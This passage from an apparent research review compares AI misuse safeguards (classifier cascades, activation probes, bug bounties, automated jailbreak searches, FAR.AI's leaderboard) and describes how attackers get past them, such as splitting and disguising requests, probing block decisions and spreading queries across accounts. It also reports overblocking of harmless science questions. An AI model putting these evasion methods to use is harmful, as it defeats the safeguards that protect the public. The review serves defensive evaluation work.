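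The researchers compared classifiers on about 7,000 earlier exchanges with human attackers whose work they had never used for training. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, better than the cascade's lightweight classifier and almost as good as the accurate one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a drawback for anyone whose customers are scientists. This was a static test, and none of the attackers had been trying to get past a probe. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

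In the production system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the classifier gives a disguised answer a logit of −1 (a 27% chance of harm) and the probe gives it a logit of 3 (a 95% chance). The combined logit is 1.2, or about 77%, so the system could still block an answer that the classifier alone would have rated probably harmless. The combination helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the 7,000 exchanges, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure its performance, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

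Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible, but the bounty was the only test in which people could adapt to the production system. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic needs a new one for each new model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that Google DeepMind also uses cascades that begin with a probe. A small developer can do the same only if it runs the main model itself, because a company that rents a model over the internet normally can't access its activations.

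### The results for all four systems

The table shows the results that Cunningham and colleagues report. Computing cost is relative to the old design, which they set at 100.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Computing cost | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
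| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas its first-generation classifiers added 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. The improvement is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073%. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade. The production figure comes from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything.

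The 0.05% doesn't necessarily apply to later products either. Understanding AI's article on the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, reports that the question "What is protein?" made Anthropic's filters switch the user to a less capable model. The same question soon got a normal answer, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce such errors. Anthropic had made the filters strict because the underlying model was so good at hacking.

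### Whether the differences could be chance

The production system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the old design's, but that rate is based on a single finding. Cunningham and colleagues do not test whether the differences between the systems could be due to chance. The calculations below use their counts but do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the old design and the production system were equally weak, so that every query had the same chance of leading to a high-risk vulnerability. The production system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 22.2%, so each of the 14 findings would have a 22.2% chance of being in the production system. The probability that at most one of them would be is

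0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

If the two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the production system's rate runs from less than 1% of the old design's rate to about 1.8 times that rate, so the production system could be much better than the old design or somewhat worse.

The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the cascade, so neither result alone clearly shows an improvement over the old design. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, and is reasonable because all three read the answer together with the request. They received 58.8% of all queries, so about 12 of the 21 findings would be expected, but they accounted for only 8. If all the systems were equally weak, a share that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This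 is moderate evidence that the newer systems as a group are harder to break, but there is very little evidence that the production system is the best of them.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production system. Participants had found four in the old design, but it received more queries. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, there would still have been about a 37% chance of all four being found in the old one.

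These figures probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the findings as independent. A participant who discovers one way past a classifier may soon find several related ones, and a few skilled people can account for most of a campaign's results. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system, or 114 queries an hour. At that rate, some participants were probably using scripts, and thousands of slightly varied automatic queries may take less thought than a dozen written by hand.

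Cunningham and colleagues also report that the one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The researchers acknowledge that this measure depends on how much testing a system received.

### What changed between the campaigns

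Anthropic also changed the rules for the campaigns against the cascade and the production system. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for answers at least three-quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones and their grading rubrics for practice, and let them query the model without using up credits.

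Some of these changes should have produced more findings, since participants had better guidance and more to gain from a complete success. Others could have made the newer systems look stronger than they were. When queries are free, people may send more of them for each discovery, which lowers the rate per query. Someone who could get answers to six questions but not eight also had less reason to report it. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

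The models that the classifiers guarded also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on the comparison between the old design and the exchange classifier, because the classifiers provide most of the protection, and the first bounty's results support this view. The classifiers in the last two systems were also built on newer models, so the campaigns compare whole systems and cannot isolate the benefit of any one design change.

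### Experts and the limits of the bounty

The universal jailbreaks that experts found in the cascade weaken the case for the production system more than any of these statistical problems. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries to the cascade, nearly three times as many as the production system later received. The same kind of result for the production system therefore deserves little confidence, especially as Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable attack on it by outside experts.

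Anthropic regards bounties and specialist teams as complementary. It says a bounty brings in many different reports from a wide range of people, while specialists find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The government testers, for instance, built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal.

The attacks have continued since the study. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying any significant change to its classifiers. More than 100 people a month had taken part in its bounty programme since May 2025, and the top reward had risen to $45,000. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public in that time. Bounty participants and outside testers had found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, although the fixes took longer than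 it had hoped.

The delay matters because Anthropic's safety argument depends on fixing weaknesses as well as resisting attacks. Finding a weakness before criminals do helps much less if it then goes unfixed for long. In 2025, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks requiring a new design would take weeks or months to address.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

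A model that has to piece together a scattered request and disguise its answer has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered only 32.3% and 49% correctly under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer.

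The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. An attacker using the first method would get answers to hard questions that were little better than chance.

Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this loss in performance, because its size differed so much between the two attacks. If one disguise reduces performance far less than another, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less. The bounty also selected for attacks that did little damage to the answers, since an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it retained at least half of an unguarded model's detail on six questions. A science test may also exaggerate the loss, since it requires reasoning, while some dangerous questions only require recalling a known fact.

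Anthropic has also used human participants to measure how much one jailbreak reduces a model's usefulness. In a trial described in its 2025 safeguards report, 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet.

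With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also disrupted the group that used it, though Anthropic gave its members an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would damage the model's answers as much.

### Synthetic tests and faults in the surrounding software

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from building and deploying the classifiers that developers need regular attacks by people as well as tests with generated prompts. Tests with generated prompts are quick enough to run after every change, but a developer who relies on them alone may end up with a classifier that has learned to pass those particular tests. In 2025, for example, an Anthropic classifier system that was nearly ready for release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attacks made by applying known jailbreak techniques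 to harmful questions, according to the company's safeguards report. Human attackers still found several methods that worked.

Adversarial testing covers only the misuse that organisers ask testers to attempt. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe an extra layer in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse after it has answered. They report that since June 2026 this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the layer caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful. That false-positive rate is far too high for blocking conversations, but the layer's scores can help people decide which ones to review.

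Cunningham and colleagues also warn that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, even if the classifier is perfect. The first bounty had already exposed one such fault, and Anthropic has since said it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as real vulnerabilities. According to its February 2026 report, Anthropic also sends identical test prompts through its own platform and Amazon's and Google's cloud services to check that the classifiers block the same content on each.

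These checks did not prevent a much larger failure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Claude. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them lacked screening that could stop someone who wanted help with a weapon.

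Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. For most of those eleven months, anyone hired as a contractor could use the model without the classifiers, and Anthropic was also paying people to look for ways past them.

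## Attacks generated by machine

Developers also use language models to write far more attacks than people could, both to test classifiers and to train them. Real requests for help with a weapon are rare, so a developer training a classifier to recognise them has to make up most of the examples.

### Training examples from written rules

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. Their rules for chemical weapons class acquiring and producing restricted chemicals as harmful, and school chemistry and household products as harmless. They also class serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as hacking into a power grid, as harmless, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons.

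A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers on each topic, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They also add harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate a new training set without collecting anything by hand.

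Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained the contractors' harmless text. These examples helped because the researchers set each threshold to keep false positives below a limit. A classifier that mistakes chemistry homework for weapons research needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

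The pipeline can also include automated red teaming. The researchers describe known jailbreak techniques to a helpful-only model and ask it for new attacks, including long conversations. They keep an attack only if it draws out a harmful answer that resembles what an unguarded model would have written. They added the resemblance requirement because many attacks that seemed to succeed had drawn out responses that didn't answer the question, and training on those attacks made the classifiers worse. The remaining attacks, together with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

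The evidence on whether machine-generated attacks help train classifiers is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that the attacks improved the classifiers used in the first bounty. But they left them out when training the next classifiers, because the harmless questions that came with the attacks were too close to the forbidden topics and interfered with training. Anthropic's best-known automated result, a fall in successful attacks from 86% to under 5%, therefore comes from classifiers trained on rules, rewordings and known jailbreaks, without data from automated red teaming.

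### The fall from 86% to under 5%

To build this test, the researchers combined techniques from published jailbreaks, their own attacks on prototypes, and text changes such as translation and ciphers. They applied the combinations to ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded every prompt that failed even against a helpful-only model. Most of the replayed bounty prompts had also failed against such a model.

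The main result covers 5,681 attacks built from techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training failed to block 86% of them. Adding the classifiers reduced that to under 5%.

The attacks were less new for the output classifier than this description suggests, because the new techniques altered the requests and the output classifier receives only the answers. It did better on these attacks than on those built from familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar jailbreaks more often damaged the model's answers, which made the answers look suspicious. If so, some of the attacks the classifier caught would have been of limited use to an attacker anyway. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in the collection these 5,681 came from, but this probably made little difference because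 there were only two thresholds to adjust.

The test is static despite the new techniques, because the prompts stayed the same whether or not the classifiers blocked them. Some came from people who had adapted their attacks to a guarded system, but that system was an earlier prototype. At a success rate just under 5%, as many as 284 of the attacks worked. An adaptive attacker would start with those, work out what they had in common and build on it.

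### Larger classifiers, more data and more rewordings

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy when the attack techniques were new to them. In a separate experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, more training data improved results substantially. More kinds of rewording generally helped too, although the researchers tested this with only a quarter of the data.

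Larger classifiers also generally made fewer mistakes on specialist questions from two exam benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, when the researchers held robustness constant. The Haiku classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which covers a broad range of subjects, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On chemistry questions from ordinary chatbot users, they blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused.

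A small guard costs less to run and delays each answer less, which gives a small developer good reasons to choose one. These experiments suggest it will miss more disguised attacks and block more legitimate technical questions than a larger guard trained the same way. But training can make up for size, since the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, when Sonnet was used as the classifier with only written instructions or 32 examples. So a small guard with plenty of well-chosen training data may be a better choice than a large general-purpose model with a careful prompt.

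The best classifiers started from a version of Haiku that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues think that ordinary safety training gives a model a broader idea of harm, which conflicts with the specific one in the rules. A guard built from a finished chat model may have the same problem.

The scaling results support few conclusions beyond this. Anthropic used its own private models, so the experiments don't show how much small size weakens any particular open guard. The classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, and a guard that has to recognise a dozen kinds of harm probably needs more capacity and more data to be as accurate on each. All the measurements used static attacks, so they don't show whether a larger classifier would hold out longer against an attacker who adapts.

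### A search that defeated two companies' classifiers

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated search had defeated Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in running costs and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210.

The resulting jailbreaks worked on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. UK AISI scored each answer by the technical details it contained. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the average score rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting. Against OpenAI's, it reached 75.6%. The search relied only on whether the system had blocked each request, which any user can see. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded with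 so little information.

The running costs are misleading on their own because they leave out months of research and development. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute also relied on a simple jailbreak, found by a person, to get the main model to answer requests that had got past the classifier.

The search then took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic and 800,000 against OpenAI. At those prices, each query cost at most 0.05 cents. For comparison, participants in Anthropic's later campaigns sent a total of 695,000 queries to the oldest of its four systems. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

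UK AISI also points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who have less time and may be able to make fewer queries. That is a fair point about the search itself, but it is less reassuring about the jailbreaks the search finds, because novices can use those too. UK AISI tried to limit this risk by publishing no code or attack text and withholding some details of the method.

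The exemption from bans makes the result less alarming for Anthropic and OpenAI, but an attacker who downloads an open guard needs no exemption and can send as many queries as their hardware allows. They would still need the expertise, unless someone released a tool that supplied it.

### Watching for patterns across requests

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of search, because the method is general and doesn't depend on one flaw that a developer could patch. It recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A search needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak, and these are much easier to notice than the single successful request a person may need to get a dangerous answer.

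If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, about the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, a harmless user who sends 2,000 requests would be blocked once on average. If the blocks were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million, so ten blocks would be a good reason to review the account.

Wrong blocks are not independent. A chemistry student may trigger a classifier every day, as the results on GPQA suggest, so an automatic ban after ten blocks would punish many of the people with the best reasons to ask. An attacker can also get around the ban by using several accounts, although this makes the search harder. If only a tenth of the 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system had led to blocks, an attacker who kept every account below ten would have needed more than 7,000 accounts.

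Both companies developed measures against this attack after UK AISI warned them, and they kept working with the institute to test their defences. UK AISI gives no details of the measures, so their strength is hard to judge.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its flagship model released in September, an account that passes certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then apply stricter blocking, remove access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban the account. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days earlier, adds that the company improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations and widened what its monitoring takes into account for high-risk users.

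One of these measures directly helps small developers. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole product. A developer who runs an open model behind an open guard has to do this work alone. Counting blocks per user is easy to program, but someone still has to review the accounts that stand out. The count would also miss an attacker who developed a jailbreak entirely on a private copy of the guard before using it.

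### Automated tests of the newest models

OpenAI's safeguard testing for Astra shows how large automated red teaming has become. One measured part of it took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The estimate covers only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks or those that assisted them, so the total was larger.

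The tests covered cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI attacked the model together with its safeguards. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing, tried systematic variations on established attacks, and ran automated searches for new methods. The replayed jailbreaks revealed no material decline in protection. In cybersecurity, neither the replayed jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. The automated searches found additional jailbreaks, which got the system to help develop exploits. OpenAI responded with mitigations and says it is still testing them.

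This finding is useful, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many jailbreaks the searches found or how widely each one worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary for the same release, describes the new rounds of automated red teaming as a way to validate improvements but doesn't mention that they found more jailbreaks.

Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming had access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find, which is surely right, and it makes the tests more demanding. But because of it, the figure of 200,000 GPU-hours does not indicate how much computing an outside attacker would need.

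The system card also reports a static test of the model without its classifiers. Astra refused 97.3% of machine-written attacks that sought high-risk biological help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The gap is so large mainly because OpenAI had generated the prompts to break earlier models, so it is weak evidence of how often either model would fail in ordinary use.

Half the prompts came from an attacker model whose attacks OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI gives only a combined score for both halves, but a lower bound for the unfamiliar attacks can be calculated from it. If every failure had occurred in that half, Astra would still have refused about 94.6% of the unfamiliar biology attacks. For cybersecurity attacks, where its overall refusal rate was 91.5%, the bound is 83%. Some of what Astra learned therefore carried over to a new attacker, although OpenAI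 had chosen both attackers.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test in which attackers could respond to a model's answers over several turns. A model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts, which is a much stricter measure than an average refusal rate. Astra did better than earlier models here too.

Anthropic's latest summaries of cybersecurity tests are less specific and don't state how many attacks the company generated or how long it searched. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, says the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same for that model. These findings don't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

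Anthropic also gained some of this protection by using a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless or borderline requests. It describes the margin for Opus 5.5 as temporary while it works to reduce false positives. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

### What people and machines have found

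Machines can generate more attacks than people can and repeat them more easily. Sharma and colleagues recommend repeat tests because a new version of a classifier can improve overall while becoming much weaker against one type of jailbreak. It would be impractical for a company to ask hundreds of bounty participants to redo their work every time it adjusted a threshold.

Until 2026, however, people seem to have found most of the new kinds of weakness reported in published work on these classifiers. Bounty participants exposed the 128-token fault and the weaknesses behind reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks. Automated attacks in that period mostly recombined known techniques, because developers had built the generators from lists of them. Anthropic found in 2025 that a classifier could block nearly all of these automated attacks and still fail against people.

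Even then the division was not strict, since the government testers' software could turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. The February 2026 search beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human attack, and OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had done so. OpenAI also reports that, during its work on GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks through intensive automated red teaming and improved the system's safeguards to cover them.

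OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks for Astra, whereas four private red-teaming firms, which combined human expertise with automated methods, found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much worse at the task. The comparison is too uneven to show that machines are now better than people at finding jailbreaks. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, but OpenAI doesn't say that they could read the model's reasoning, as its own red-teamers could. It also doesn't say how many hours the firms worked, and it may have judged its own discoveries by a different standard.

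Automated searches can now find universal jailbreaks. It is harder to establish whether they find new kinds of weakness, because a thousand successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness, and OpenAI has not described the jailbreaks its searches found.

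## Independent comparisons of deployed safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI test their safeguards with different questions, graders and rules, so readers cannot tell from their published results whose are stronger. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and published a ranking called the AI Security Leaderboard. FAR.AI attacked each model through its API, the interface that paying customers' software uses, so the results describe the model together with any filters the company had put around it, not a classifier alone.

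### How FAR.AI built the attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are main techniques, which carry the harmful request, for instance by placing it inside an unfinished document. The others change the setting or the form of the request, or add a follow-up message after the model has answered. FAR.AI tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Software picked 1,000 at random. One red-teamer put together the other 500, using the 23 main techniques about equally and drawing on experience to choose what to add to each.

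The attacks had to draw answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half are technical requests for information with almost no innocent use. Two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical and make the harmful purpose plain.

Running every attack on every request for four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers screened the attacks first. In each domain, they tried each attack on eight requests and then on another 24, dropping it if it succeeded on fewer than half in either round. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of them. The screening probably removed few effective attacks, since one that works three-quarters of the time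 would pass the first round about 97% of the time.

### Two models that held and two that did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

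The totals are 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model. FAR.AI tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier and also found none.

An attack that works in several domains counts once in these totals but once per domain in FAR.AI's domain results, which raises the overall cost per jailbreak relative to the domain figures. If a search costs $100 in each of five domains and finds one attack that works in all of them, the cost per jailbreak is $500 overall but $100 in each domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, which is lower than the overall $58 partly because of this difference in counting.

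Even if none of the 448 successful attacks was counted twice, they represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, because they all use the same 67 techniques and many differ only in what surrounds the request. Timm and colleagues found that the random and expert-guided attacks did best against the same models in the same domains, and concluded that the expert had improved attacks on known weak points but found no new ones. This is unsurprising, because the expert could only recombine techniques the random search already used.

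### How to price a jailbreak that nobody found

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the average cost of a universal jailbreak is the money spent on random search divided by the number found. This can't be calculated when none are found, so Timm and colleagues use a standard statistical bound instead. If a share p of possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. With 95% confidence, no more than about three attacks in a thousand are universal, so someone drawing them at random would have to test at least 333 on average. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost about $14,200.

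This is a bound on an average, so a particular attacker could spend much less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks were universal, about one attacker in four would find one within the first hundred tries, for roughly $4,300. The bound also depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, and would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried 10,000 and still found no universal one. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break.

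FAR.AI says the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold, but this compares a simple average with a bound from a more elaborate model of the attacker. The report also applies the elaborate attacker model to the weaker systems, which gives a median cost across the five domains of $164 for Grok 4.5 (a gap of at least 87-fold) and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (at least 36-fold). The ranking is the same on either measure.

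These costs apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and uses only the kinds of attack it can build. An attacker with a different method could pay far less or far more. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search, which FAR.AI excluded from its test because the search adapts to the target, cost only a few hundred dollars to run.

### Filters and the results in biology

Biology was the exception to the poor results, as random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks found none for Grok 4.5 either, though they had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI was therefore wrong to announce that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

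One likely reason is that all four companies filter biology requests before the model answers. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests undisguised and recorded how often the API rejected them before the model wrote anything. Every company's API rejected at least 80% of the biology requests. Anthropic's also rejected every request in the other four domains. Google's rejected almost nothing outside biology, and SpaceXAI's rejected little outside biology and chemistry.

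However, filtering at this point does not explain all the results. SpaceXAI's API rejected 39% of the undisguised chemistry requests, yet Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in chemistry on FAR.AI's more elaborate measure. OpenAI's API rejected very few chemistry requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemistry attack. The model's training may have been enough, or a later filter may have blocked the answers. An outsider who sees only the final response often can't tell which.

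Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each undisguised request ten times, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, including seven of the 36 about radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the other three models gave a harmful answer to more than one request.

FAR.AI's comparison with human labels also found that the graders behind the biology result missed a third of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses were probably not spread evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed, but some of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that narrowly failed in biology may have been universal.

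Grading errors are less likely to explain the results on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks.

### What FAR.AI left out

The most important limit is that the attacks were static. The red-teamer drew on past experience for the 500 combinations, but nobody revised an attack after seeing how a particular model responded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and FAR.AI's accompanying Minimal Standard sets only a minimum acceptable level of resistance. FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gives little reason to think that automated searches like those OpenAI ran during development would now find nothing.

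FAR.AI also does not report how often each system refuses harmless requests, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a system's resistance comes from avoiding whole subjects. Claude Fable 5, which resisted every attack, had been unusually strict at launch. Overblocking can do harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

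The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that some disguises greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the ranking was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. They do differ, but FAR.AI's threshold already excluded attacks that worked on only a few requests, and the remaining 249 are hard to dismiss without evidence that the answers were useless. SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

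FAR.AI also works with some of the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many leading developers before release. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says it reported a weakness to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose later models did much better on the same test. A company that has already seen FAR.AI's attacks can prepare for similar ones, which could improve its rank without any favouritism. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Google had received such reports too.

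### Other rankings

Earlier and later comparisons mostly agree with FAR.AI's ranking. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces results from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. On HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests within that benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. All four scored at least 0.92 on an easier set in the same benchmark, so a company could have made its model look nearly as safe as the others by choosing that test. A security index from F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August 2026 (*capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

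But the order changes with the kind of attack. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a newer comparison that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, followed closely by Anthropic's. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding because the two comparisons tested different models against different threats. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not measure.

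### Attacks that build up over a conversation

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how Cisco's researchers compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent about 30,000 single prompts. To test what happens when an attacker persists, they also made nearly 7,000 attacks over several messages, for example by gradually escalating or by rephrasing a request the model had refused.

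The longer attacks were usually much more successful. The success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models resisted single prompts best, but the longer attacks succeeded against them 11% to 16% of the time. These figures are averages over many attacks, so even the higher ones don't show that any single strategy worked on most requests, which is part of FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak.

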